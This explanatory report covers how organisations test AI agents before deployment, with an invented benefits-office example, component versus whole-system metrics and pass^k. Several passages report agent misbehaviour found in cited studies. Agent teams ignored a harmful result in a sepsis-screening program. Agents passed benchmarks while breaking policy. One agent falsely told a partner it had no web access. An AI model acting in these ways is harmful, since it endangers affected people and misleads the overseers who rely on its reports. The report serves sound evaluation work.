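# Testing AI agents before deployment: whole-system measures, part-by-part tests and comparison with human workers

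## What is tested before an agent goes to work

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing an organisation does before it lets an AI agent handle real work. An AI agent here means software built around a large language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to instructions. Unlike a simple chatbot, an agent takes several steps towards a goal and acts on other computer systems. For example, it can look up a record, change it and send a letter about the change. The evaluation has to establish whether the agent does the job and whether its results are better than those of the organisation's current staff.

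In older tests of language models, the tester simply asked a question and marked the model's answer. An agent changes its surroundings as it works, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats this problem as central to testing agents. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) reported that 82% of executives planned to adopt agents within one to three years, but that most organisations were still unsure how to evaluate them.

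### An agent and its parts

This report uses one example throughout, and everything in it, including the figures, is invented. A city benefits office wants an agent to take over the handling of claimants' changes of circumstances, such as a rent increase or a son moving out. The agent reads the claimant's message, finds her record, applies the benefit rule, updates the record and writes to tell her what she will now receive. Case officers do this work today, and audits show that they decide 90% of such cases correctly.

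The office's *workflow* for this type of case is the full sequence of steps from the claimant's message to the letter in the post, whoever performs them. The case officers and the team leaders who directly supervise them are the *operational workers*. Their 90% is a *human baseline*, which is the measured performance of people, or of the process they run, on the work the agent is meant to take on.

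There is no agreed definition of an agent, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contains a usable list of an agent's parts. The table applies that list to the benefits office.

| Part | What it does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets the input and generates the next step | A language model from an outside supplier |
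| Instructions | Set the agent's role and limits in ordinary language | A page of text on which changes to handle and which to pass on |
| Memory | Keeps information for later steps or later cases | Notes on the claimant's earlier messages |
| Planning and reasoning | Breaks the task into steps | The choice to check the tenancy date before working out the new amount |
| Tools | Let the agent act on other systems | Record search, benefit calculator, record editor, letter template |
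| Protocols | Give agents a standard way to exchange data with tools and with other agents | The connection to the case database |
| Controls | Limit access, block unsafe actions, require human approval | No access to bank details; a stop before any large cut in payment |
| Logging and monitoring | Keep a trace of what the agent did | A dated list of every lookup and edit |

An *agent system* is a language model together with its instructions, tools, memory, controls and any other agents it works with. Engineers often call the software around the model the *harness*. A *component* is one part of the system that a tester can examine alone, such as the search that retrieves the claimant's record or the step that calls the calculator. Planning is hard to examine alone because it is mostly something the model has learned to do rather than a separate piece of software.

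A score on a complete task measures the model and the harness together, as both *When Agents Fail* (2026) and Anthropic point out. In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) ran two complete agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on the same prompts. On the 23 prompts they recorded in most detail, each system fully completed 26%, but OpenClaw took about three times as long on average and its peak memory use was about nineteen times as high. Completion rates alone would not have shown this gap. Salman and colleagues treat it as a difference between whole systems, since model, prompts, tools, permissions and settings all contributed to it. An organisation that buys an agent similarly gets a whole system, so it has to test the system as a whole.

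### Three objects of evaluation

The benefits office could begin by testing the record search. It would prepare 200 messages, each matched to a known claimant, and count how often the search returns the right record. That count is a *component-level metric*, a score for one part measured on inputs prepared for that part. It helps the engineer who maintains the search, but the head of the office still can't tell from it whether claimants would receive the right money.

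She needs a *system-level metric* for that, which is a score for the whole agent system on a complete task, from the request to the final state of the world. The tester gives the agent the claimant's message and, when the agent has finished, checks the record and the letter. The agent's statement that it has finished does not count as evidence. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent tells the customer that the flight is booked, and the tester should check the database for a reservation.

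*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional tasks, separates four levels of testing: the answer, the artifact (a document or other product), the state of the environment and the workflow. In the benefits office, the answer would be the new weekly amount, the artifact would be the letter, and the environment would be the case database. An agent can succeed at one level and fail at another. It may work out the correct amount and write a good letter but never save the change, or it may save the change but also overwrite the claimant's address. To catch such errors, WorkBench, one of the benchmarks in the survey, compares five databases with the correct outcome and counts unwanted side effects. *Read and Ignore* (2026), which tests agents in public-service scenarios, identifies the near-term risk as omitted work and documents that contradict the records.

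The third object is the working arrangement, which consists of the agent, the people who check and complete its work, and the rules that divide the labour between them. The rule that decides which of the agent's cases a person reviews is the *oversight policy*. For example, it might require an officer to review every case in which the agent proposes to cut a payment. The arrangement will be more accurate than the agent alone if the officers catch most of its mistakes. If they approve everything the agent proposes, it will be no more accurate, and the office will still have to pay for the checking. IMDA counts human approval among the agent's own controls, so the border between system and arrangement is partly a matter of convention. Here, the mechanism that pauses the agent for review counts as part of the agent system, but the officer who reviews the case does not.

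A *socio-technical comparison* sets one whole working arrangement, with its people, rules and software, against another, rather than a model against a person. The officers in the example already have a calculator, templates, a manual and a colleague at the next desk, and the 90% is the result of the officers and these aids together. The three objects therefore support different conclusions. A benchmark pass, as Salman and colleagues put it, establishes technical capability under specified conditions, while claims about labour productivity require measuring the organisation.

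Whatever the office chooses to test, it needs a *success criterion*, a rule fixed in advance for which completed cases count as correct. The office might require the right amount, the right start date, no changes to other fields and a letter that agrees with the record. How high the score must then be is a separate decision that reflects values about acceptable performance, according to van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) in *Results-Actionability Gap*. They complain that discussions of evaluation often conflate such decisions.

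When the office compares the agent with its staff, it makes the second decision by setting a *non-inferiority margin* before the test. This is the largest shortfall against the existing process that the office will accept. With a margin of two percentage points, the agent would pass only if the test could rule out a true accuracy below 88%. An office might accept a small shortfall because claimants would get an answer the same day, but it should say so before it sees the results.

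Language models do not produce the same output every time, so one success may be luck. The measure *pass^k* is the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of *k* separate attempts. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, of succeeding in all of three independent attempts. In a *shadow run*, the agent handles live cases but its output has no effect. The officers decide every case as usual, and the agent's versions go into a file for comparison.

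### A recommendation in three sentences

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) argue in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* that evaluation before deployment must use system-level, task-specific and comprehensive metrics "rather than general, component-level evaluations". They say it should also allow socio-technical comparison with existing human-based systems, and should therefore be developed in close collaboration with operational workers.

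Schmitz and colleagues write little more than three sentences about testing, in a short paper on whether the oversight structures of public bodies can cope with agents, and they rely on citations. For system-level metrics they cite SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the paper *AI Agents That Matter*. Their example of a component-level evaluation is ToolSword, a study of safety problems in how models use tools. For the comparison with human workers, and for the workers' role, they cite a 2019 paper by Selbst and others on what computer scientists lose when they abstract a system from its social setting.

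They interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency, recruited through a certificate course that Schmitz coordinated. The interviews show how these agencies approve and supervise digital projects, and how little capacity staff outside the digital units have for extra duties. The interviews do not compare ways of evaluating an agent, so they do not fill the gap.

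Each reason needs to be examined separately, because one could fail while the others hold. Whole-task scores might be the right basis for deciding whether to launch, even if component tests remain the quickest way to find a fault. A comparison with staff might be desirable but too expensive for a small office. The argument for involving operational workers also relies on an unstated step. A fair comparison needs an accurate account of how the work is done now, and the people who do it presumably know things that the manual leaves out. That is plausible, but whether involving them produces better tests needs to be established by evidence.

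Later guidance supports the recommendation in part. IMDA recommends whole-system tests in addition to part-by-part tests. It wants organisations to test overall task execution and entire workflows, and also to check whether the agent calls the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order. It also wants agents tested both individually and together. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, is closer to the position of Schmitz and colleagues. It treats several cooperating agents as one system when authorising them, because perfectly certified parts can still produce collective behaviour that breaches policy. It lists benchmarks against human performance among the possible evidence for release, and recommends involving subject experts, end users and supervisors from the start. Both documents draw on the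 experience of companies and practitioners, so their agreement reflects professional opinion. Neither reports an experiment on evaluation methods.

### What organisations do

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) looked at how teams evaluate agents already at work. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main analysis keeps the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

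Only 39% had compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, meaning existing software or people doing the work. Another 26% said no alternative existed. The remaining third or so must have chosen the survey's only other answer, that alternatives might exist but the respondent had not formally compared them. The benefits office would be in that group if it launched its agent without comparing the agent with its officers.

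Benchmark sets, which Pan and colleagues define as curated sets of tasks with expected outputs, were rarer still. Of the 20 case-study teams, 15 (75%) worked without one. These teams relied on A/B tests, in which different users get different versions, as well as user feedback and monitoring in production. Most of that evidence becomes available only once real users have the agent. The other five teams built their own sets, one from scratch with expert-labelled answers and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

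In the survey, 74% of respondents relied on experts, operators or end users to check outputs, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used rule-based checks; respondents could pick several methods. The 74% covers checks on live agents as well as testing before launch, such as an engineer approving each action of a live agent, because the question asked which methods currently integrated into the system gave respondents confidence in its output.

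The interviews suggest several reasons. Some agents do work that nobody did before. Others, such as one human resources agent, replace a mixture of human steps, old software and document systems, so the team has no single thing to compare them with. Regulated fields lack public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. When every client has its own tools and procedures, a test set made for one is of little use for another. Feedback can also be slow. The builders of an insurance agent learn of its errors through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Programmers get feedback faster because they can compile the code and run the tests.

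These obstacles are real, but they don't apply equally in every case. The benefits office has an existing process, a written rule for most cases and an archive of past decisions, so it could not plausibly claim that no alternative exists.

Interviewed teams that made comparisons often measured productivity by total time to completion, and some reported that their agents were ten times as fast as people. Speed matters to a claimant who is waiting for money, but it isn't evidence that the amount is right. Pan and colleagues also report that 83% of those who had made a comparison would choose the agent, though these respondents had built an agent and seen it reach users.

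The percentages are uncertain because only 31 people answered the question on methods. Every evaluation question was optional and came in an extra block that respondents could decline. The 39% who had made a comparison were 12 people. If the 31 were a random sample, the 95% interval around 39% would run from about 24% to 56%, but they were not. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, agent-building events and an online course. Some teams could not give interviews because of company policy, and most of the case-study teams were in the Americas. The 86 also leave out agents that failed their tests and never launched. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems, 34% of 47 had made a comparison.

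The respondents were also builders, and 15 of the 20 case-study agents served outside companies, some of which may have run comparisons that the builders never saw. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

A smaller study had similar findings. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models. Their practices ranged from informal "vibe checks" to organised evaluation work. Some had collected plenty of results but could not act on them, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document retrieval or the model. This difficulty is a reason to keep component tests.

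Van der Maden and colleagues defend the informal checks, which others see only as bad method, as a necessary adaptation to software whose output varies. Their defence is persuasive for the early stages of design, when a team is still finding out what good output looks like, but much weaker for a decision to launch. An agent that decides 85% of cases correctly, which is worse than the officers in the benefits office, would still get through a check of ten letters without an error about one time in five.

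## Testing the parts, and why their scores do not give the system's score

A team that cannot tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document retrieval or the model has to test those parts one at a time. The team gives each part the input it would get if every earlier step had gone well.

### Three component tests

When a case needs several documents, such as the tenancy record, the household list and a note of an earlier overpayment, counting the right records is not enough to score the record search, so the tester marks every document that each test message requires. *RAG-TESTER* (2026), a method for testing systems that retrieve documents before they write an answer, defines the two usual scores. Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the search retrieves. Recall@k counts only the first *k* results, which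 makes sense if the agent reads no further. If a case needs three documents and the first five results include two of them, recall@5 is two thirds and precision over those five results is two fifths.

For tool calling, the tester gives the agent a settled decision, for example that the rent on a claim rises to 640 from 1 March, and records the calls it makes. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) scores the choice of tool, its parameters and the order of the calls separately. In one of its examples of a parameter error, an agent passes a region's name where the tool expects a machine's identifier. In the benefits office, the record editor should receive the right claim number, rent and start date, and the edit should come before the letter. The tester can also make a tool return an error and see what the agent does next.

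To test how the agent applies the rule, the tester gives it the correct household, rent, income and date of change, and compares its amount with one that an experienced officer worked out. Because the facts are correct, if the amounts differ, either the agent applied the rule wrongly or the officer made a mistake.

### From four part scores to a range

Suppose the agent reads the message correctly in 98% of test cases, finds the right record in 97%, applies the rule correctly in 95%, and saves the change and writes the letter correctly in 98%.

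Each component test estimates how often one step comes out right when it receives correct input. The first step always works from the real message, and each later step receives correct input if all the steps before it came out right. A case is therefore correct exactly when all four steps would come out right given correct input. This assumes that no step repairs an earlier mistake, that nothing goes wrong between steps, and that the test cases resemble the office's real ones.

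If the steps also fail independently of one another, the four rates can simply be multiplied:

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.885

Independence means a case that fails at one step is no more likely than any other to fail at the next. The office has little reason to believe that, because a muddled message about a shared flat is hard to read, and the rule for shared flats is probably hard to apply as well.

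Without independence, the part scores give only a range. In 1,000 cases the four steps would fail on 20, 30, 50 and 20 cases respectively. At worst these failures never fall on the same case, so 120 cases go wrong and 880 come out right. At best the smaller groups of failures all lie among the 50 cases that the rule step gets wrong, and 950 come out right. In general, the system's accuracy is at least one minus the sum of the error rates and at most the accuracy of the weakest part:

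1 − (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.02) = 0.88 ≤ system accuracy ≤ 0.95

If difficult cases tend to be difficult for every step, the errors overlap and the true figure is above 88.5%. The officers' 90% is inside the range, so the part scores cannot show whether the agent is more accurate than the officers.

The lower end equals the 88% that the office's two-point margin allows, but the office still needs the whole-task test because the part scores are estimates. With 200 test cases, a measured 95% for the rule step is compatible with a true rate from about 91% to 97%, and at 91% the lower end falls to 84%. The range also widens as steps are added. An agent with ten steps, each 98% accurate, could be right in as few as 80% of cases or as many as 98%.

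### How a system leaves the range

Each of the three assumptions can fail, and then the true figure may lie outside the range altogether.

An agent may recover from its own errors. It might see that the name on the record differs from the name in the message, and search again. A check of this kind can also do harm, by stopping or altering a case that was going well. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, give a formula for the net effect:

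change in success rate = *p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*

Here *p* is the share of cases that fail without the check, *r* is the share of those failures that the check corrects, and *d* is the share of successes that it turns into failures. The benefits agent succeeds in 88.5% of cases without a check, so *p* is 11.5%. A check that corrects 60% of the failures and causes no new ones raises the success rate to 95.4%, above the top of the range. A check that corrects 40% of the failures but turns 6% of the successes into failures lowers the rate to 87.8%, just below the bottom of the range.

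How much an agent recovers depends on what it can do after a warning. Zhang and Chang's review describes an experiment with a coding agent called RestartSmart. The agent solved 66.6% of its tasks without intervention, 66.8% when a warning made it start again from scratch, and 71.8% when the restart kept its earlier edits. Testing the warnings alone could not have predicted the difference between the two restarts.

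The mix of cases in real work can also differ from the mix in the test set. Suppose the rule step is right in 97% of simple cases and 77% of complicated ones, and one test case in ten is complicated. The step then scores 95% on the test. If complicated cases make up 40% of the office's real work, the same step is right only 89% of the time. With the other three scores unchanged, the agent's range falls to between 82% and 89%, so even at the top of the range it scores below the officers.

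Errors can also arise when one part passes its output to another. The search might return a date as 03/04, meaning 3 April, and the rule step might read it as 4 March, even though both parts pass their own tests. If this spoils 3% of the cases that would otherwise have been correct, the share of correct cases falls from 88.5% to 85.8%.

Researchers have found many faults of this type. *MASLab* (2025), a collection of multi-agent systems, includes an error analysis of one called AgentVerse. Output in the wrong format caused between 22% and 57% of its failures, depending on the set of questions. Those shares are not typical, because the case was chosen as an outlier and run on a fairly small model. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an agent that could fetch web pages through shell scripts but told its partner that it had no access, because its usual browser tool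 was switched off. A test of the scripts would have found nothing wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had supplied any substantial evidence.

### Studies that measured both levels

The problem predates agents built on large language models. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, assembled 16 dialogue systems for tasks such as booking a restaurant or a train. They scored the modules separately, then had a simulated user pursue the same 1,000 goals with each complete system. A conversation counted as a success only if, within 20 turns, the system gave all the requested information and offered something that met every constraint.

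Systems with a better module for understanding the user's sentences did perform better overall. But among the three most accurate state trackers, which keep a list of what the user has asked for, the higher a tracker's component score, the fewer tasks the whole system completed. The gap between component and system results was largest for replies, where replacing a module that picked stock sentences with a generator whose wording was much closer to reference replies cut the success rate by almost half. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that leaving out or repeating facts harms such a system more than clumsy wording does, which would mean that the component test measured the wrong quality.

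They also explain that single-turn tests mislead because they feed each module the correct output of the modules before it, while in a real conversation one error carries over into later turns. In one of their sample dialogues, the system misses the user's price range, and the user ends up asking for a postcode again and again.

Recent work on tool-using agents contains similar reversals. The table sets some from Zhang and Chang's review beside the older results.

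| What changed | Score of the part | Success on the whole task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, MILU to BERT | 83.3 → 86.2 | 77.6% → 80.9% | Takanobu and colleagues |
| State tracker, SUMBT to TRADE | 46.7% → 48.6% | 27.8% → 22.4% | Takanobu and colleagues |
| State tracker, TRADE to COMER | 48.6% → 48.8% | 22.4% → 17.3% | Takanobu and colleagues |
| Replies, stock sentences to the generator SCLSTM | 33.1 → 51.6 | 80.9% → 43.0% | Takanobu and colleagues |
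| Tool retrieval, ToolGen to HYSET | 83.1% → 84.8% | 66.9% → 69.7% | Zhang and Chang |
| Choice of data fields, SchemaRouter | 0.59 → 0.75 | 71% → 56% | Zhang and Chang |
| Tool choice, fixed list to BoR's adaptive list | 87.1% → 93.1% | 73.3% → 71.7% | Zhang and Chang |

In the last row, the agent with the adaptive list chose the right tool more often when that tool was on its list, yet it finished slightly fewer requests correctly. This can happen because the part score counts only the requests for which the right tool was on the list, and the two versions put it on the list for different requests.

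The table does not show how often reversals happen, because Zhang and Chang chose comparisons they thought would be instructive and added some to check claims in their own drafts. Only nine of their whole-task comparisons clearly kept everything after the replaced decision the same, and in two of those nine, the part's score and the task's score moved in opposite directions. Many of the differences lack error margins. Still, reversals do occur, so an office cannot assume that its agent improved because one of its parts did.

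The evidence that component scores predict system performance is stronger for retrieval. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested 15 combinations of text-search methods with up to four systems that write reports or answers from the search results, as well as ten combinations for video. Retrieval scores based on coverage, meaning how many of the needed facts the retrieved documents contain between them, rose and fell with the number of those facts in the finished text. The link was weaker for systems that search repeatedly, because they can make up for a poor search by rephrasing the query. In a smaller comparison, *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) reports a correlation close to 0.7 between one coverage-type score and human ratings of the answers, which accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings.

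Scores that measure only whether each passage is on topic predict answer quality less well. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) kept the model and its prompts fixed over 2,724 questions and varied only which of five retrieved passages the model received, and in what order. Relevance did not reliably predict answer quality, and the mismatch grew when the model received several passages instead of one. *ANN Search* (2026) degraded a search index until it found only 40% of the results that an exact search would return. Answer quality on the HotpotQA question set changed by at most 1.2%.

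That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because quality was measured with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference text. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that BERTScore does not check whether the answer is true. A letter with the wrong weekly amount could therefore score very well. For the benefits office, the lesson from the retrieval studies is to measure whether the search found everything the case needs, and to treat even that score as a rough guide.

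Akshathala and colleagues tested agents that manage cloud computing and found that an agent could succeed despite low scores on some parts, or fail despite high scores on others. In a security scenario, the agent reached its declared objective in all three runs, although it retrieved just 13.1% of the stored information it should have consulted and made its tool calls in the required order in only one run. In a cost-cutting scenario, its tool calls were complete and in the right order in all three runs, but it never finished the task because it stopped to ask permission before shutting machines down. These results also depend on how success is defined. An office that wants its agent to ask before a drastic step would count the cost-cutting runs as good behaviour.

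*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) cites an apparent counterexample, a study called PACE in which a small set of questions, none of them agent tasks, could predict overall scores on agent benchmarks. That could help a buyer draw up a shortlist of models. But an average over public benchmarks is a very different measure from the accuracy of one agent, with its own tools and instructions, on one office's cases.

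### When the parts are agents

Some organisations divide a job among several agents, each of which is then a component of the system. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of such systems at work, from seven software frameworks. They sorted the failures into 14 types, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. Two redesigns that kept the same model improved results by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, and no test of the model alone could have predicted these gains. The systems ran on models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so the frequencies of the failures are likely to change more than the types as models are replaced.

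*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of agents with a single agent on the same job, writing a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent split the work into eight modules and gave each to a separate coding agent, all of them running on the same model. The safety score was the share of patients with sepsis, among 100 test patients, that the finished program caught.

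With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about one and five points with two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither the single agent's score nor the team's result on the other task would have predicted these gaps.

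On the sepsis task, the teams ran the joined program on real data less often, discovered the harm less often, and were less likely to try to repair it when they did. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, 84% of the average gap disappeared. They call the cause diffusion of responsibility, because agents kept to their own modules even when they saw a harmful result. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

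Several of the attempted remedies required a reviewer to approve each module before its coder could finish. These reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the joined program and was allowed to change any module.

The sepsis task set a cost target as well as a safety target, and no program could meet both. A lower safety score therefore partly reflects a different choice between catching patients and saving money, so the scores are not plain error rates. A language model labelled the agents' behaviour. It knew how each run had ended, which may have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. Every model in the study came from Anthropic.

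### The case for component tests

Component tests are still necessary. An engineer can see from a whole-task score of 84% that something is wrong, but not where. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, notes that a single whole-task run can take hours and still leave the faulty component unidentified. Reading the record of the run helps, but people can disagree about which step failed. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators examined failed runs of systems with several agents. All three picked the same failing step in only 74% of cases, though at least two agreed in 96%.

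A failure in one part can also look like a failure in another. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) tested security agents on tasks where they had to obtain something early on and use it later. Checks along the way showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mostly failed to obtain what it needed, although it had seemed to be bad at the reuse. An engineer who worked from the final score would have tried to fix the reuse step, which had hardly had a chance to run.

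Component tests are also a quick way to catch regressions, which are faults introduced by a change to something that used to work. El Filali and Bedar compare this use to unit testing, in which programmers rerun small tests after every edit, and note that a change in the score then matters more than its level. A component test is also more sensitive to such changes than a whole-system test. Suppose a new version of the instructions lowers the rule step's score from 95% to 90%. If the steps fail independently, the system's score falls from 88.5% to 83.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the office would need about 430 test cases for each version of the rule step but about 860 for each version of the whole system, because errors in the other three steps add noise to the whole-task score. Each rule case is also much quicker to run, since it needs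 no search and no letter.

Access limits are a third reason. The control that keeps the agent away from bank details should refuse every forbidden request, whatever the model writes. The tester can send it such requests directly, one for each type of protected data. A whole-task test may never exercise the control, because an agent that works normally does not need bank details. Akshathala and colleagues recommend enforcing these limits with fixed rules in the software, such as role-based permissions. In their hardest scenario, protected machines changed state even though the guardrails were supposed to prevent it.

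Finally, component tests can cover rare conditions. Suppose one claimant in 500 has two tenancies at once. A whole-task test on 300 random cases has a 55% chance of including no such claimant, but a tester can write 50 of these cases for the rule step in an afternoon. The tester can also simulate a database timeout halfway through an edit as often as necessary. Whole-task cases could be built around such conditions too, but the agent may make a mistake earlier and never reach them. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, one task rarely reached the branch it was meant to test.

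Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, argues that developers can change, switch off or measure the main parts of an agent separately while keeping the same model. Memory and the controls are the easiest to isolate. The model's reasoning and the selection of material it reads are the hardest to separate from each other, because a stronger model can make up for poorly chosen material. A low score for the benefits agent's search might therefore matter less after the office switches to a stronger model, but the office would have to run whole tasks to find out.

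### Which level answers which question

Zhang and Chang distinguish between asking whether a change improves the result of the task and asking whether a better decision by one part caused the improvement. To answer the first question, including when deciding whether to launch, the tester has to run the complete task.

Answering the second question requires measuring both the part and the whole system while holding everything else constant. Zhang and Chang describe Outcome Monitors, an addition to an agent that warns it of errors and offers information for correcting them. With the addition, the agent completed 28.1% of its deliberately disrupted workflows, up from 10.9%. To test whether the timing of the warnings mattered, the experimenters moved the same number of warnings to other points in the work. The agent completed 32 of 114 workflows, against 33 with the original timing. When they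 instead removed the recovery information from the warnings in a related test, completions fell from 43 to 30 out of 114. The experiment was too small to exclude a moderate effect of timing, but an engineer would still do better to work on the recovery information first.

Component tests can answer narrower questions on their own, such as whether yesterday's edit damaged the search, whether the access control refuses a forbidden request, or how the rule step handles two tenancies. They also suggest which improvements would help most. In the benefits agent, raising the rule step from 95% to 98% would increase the independence estimate from 88.5% to 91.3%, while a perfect reading step would increase it only to 90.3%.

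An office with both whole-task and part scores can check one against the other. If the whole-task score is 82%, lower than the four part scores predict, and chance cannot account for the difference, the part scores no longer explain the agent's errors. The cause may be faults where the parts connect, or kinds of case that the component tests left out. A score of 97% would suggest that the agent recovered from some errors along the way, or that the whole-task cases were easier than those used to test the parts.

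## Measuring the whole task

The office has to write down what counts as a right case before it can find out whether its agent gets 82% or 97% of whole cases right. The rule should be exact enough for two testers to mark the same case the same way.

### From a task to a success criterion

In an invented example, a claimant writes to the benefit office on 10 March to say that her son moved out on 1 March. Under the benefit rule, her payment falls from 710 to 620 a month from 1 April. The office must send her a notice at least 14 days before any cut, giving the new amount, the reason and how to appeal. The agent finds her record, works out the new amount, saves it with the right start date and drafts the notice, but closes the case without sending it.

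The tester first states the task: given this message and a copy of the database as it stood on 10 March, bring the claim up to date and inform the claimant. She then works out the required final state from the benefit rule and adds conditions on how the agent may reach it.

| Condition | Concerns | Where the tester looks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment is 620 from 1 April | Final state | Claim record | Met |
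| No other field has changed | Final state | Record before and after | Met |
| The claimant has a notice with amount, reason and appeal route | Final state | Outgoing mail | Not met |
| The notice goes out at least 14 days before the cut | Path | Mail log | Not met |
| The agent checks the household list before it changes the payment | Path | Log of lookups | Met |

To decide whether a case succeeds, the tester scores each of these conditions 1 if it is met and 0 if it is not, then multiplies the scores, so one unmet condition fails the whole case. Averaging the scores would have given this case 60%, even though the claimant is about to lose 90 a month without warning.

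A tester who looked only at the payment record would have passed the case. A tester who included the outgoing mail in the final state would have caught the missing notice, but not a late one. If the agent had sent the notice on 28 March, the claimant would have had the right letter but just four days' warning, and the tester would have needed the condition on timing to catch the problem.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, has the same gap. A language model plays the customer of an airline or a shop, and the agent has to follow the company's written policy. A conversation succeeds if the database ends in the required state and the agent has given the customer the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the policy and still pass. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses the same kind of check and notes that the check also ignores efficiency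 and the quality of the conversation. In the security scenario of Akshathala and colleagues, the agent that completed its task in all three runs never looked up what depended on the system before changing it.

Conditions on the path can be too strict, however. Akshathala and colleagues concede that their list of expected steps may not cover every valid way of doing the job. For example, nobody is worse off if the benefits agent reads the tenancy record before the household list, even if an officer would read them in the opposite order. A path condition belongs in the criterion if the law requires the step or if skipping it exposes someone to harm.

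The criterion also has to cover cases that the agent should not finish. If the claimant doesn't say when her son left, the required final state is an unchanged claim and a question in an officer's queue. Testers also need to count unnecessary handovers separately. If the agent passes 30 of 100 ordinary cases to officers and gets 66 of the other 70 right, it is correct in 94% of the cases it completes, but it completes only 66% of all cases correctly. The office needs both numbers to know how much work is left for its staff.

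### Why a general score is not enough

A supplier may offer a public benchmark score in place of such a test. That score averages results on other organisations' tasks, which don't include the office's 14-day notice, so an agent could get the highest score and still omit the notice every time.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, attribute some of the confusion to researchers and buyers having different purposes. Researchers evaluate models to learn which changes in data or design improve them, while buyers evaluate agents to choose one for a particular job. A benchmark that is useful to researchers can therefore mislead buyers, who need current prices and results on their own kind of task.

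Public benchmarks can penalise behaviour that an office wants. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks. One benchmark, AssistantBench, includes an instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 lost accuracy with that instruction because it sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information. An office that would rather have an agent hand over a case than make a wrong payment might welcome some of this caution.

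Averages also hide differences between kinds of work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) tested six agents on 300 business tasks and reported that performance varied by 15 to 25% between domains such as customer support and compliance. The score also depends on the benchmark's harness, which the office probably won't use.

### Two agents that both average 80%

Suppose the office tries two agents on the same 100 invented cases, running each case many times and restoring the database before each attempt. The steady agent solves the same 80 cases every time and always fails the other 20. The wavering agent solves each case in 80% of attempts.

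Two agents with the same average success rate can differ on pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, and on pass@k, the probability that at least one does.

| Agent | Average | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wavering | 80% | 1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 99.8% | 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% |

Pass@k suits work where the successful attempt can be identified, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. The office has no such automatic check for benefit amounts, and it cannot take back a letter once it is mailed. Mehta uses "pass@k" for what the other sources here call pass^k, so it helps to check how a source defines the term.

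If an agent averages 80% and its attempts at the same case are independent, its pass^4 lies between the two values in the table. It cannot exceed 80%, since four successes in a row include a success on the first attempt. It is lowest, at 41%, when the agent is equally likely to succeed on every case. If some cases are easier than others, pass^4 is higher, because the easy cases raise the average of the fourth powers by more than the hard ones lower it.

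To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each case *n* times, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. Yao and colleagues use this formula:

pass^k = average over all cases of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

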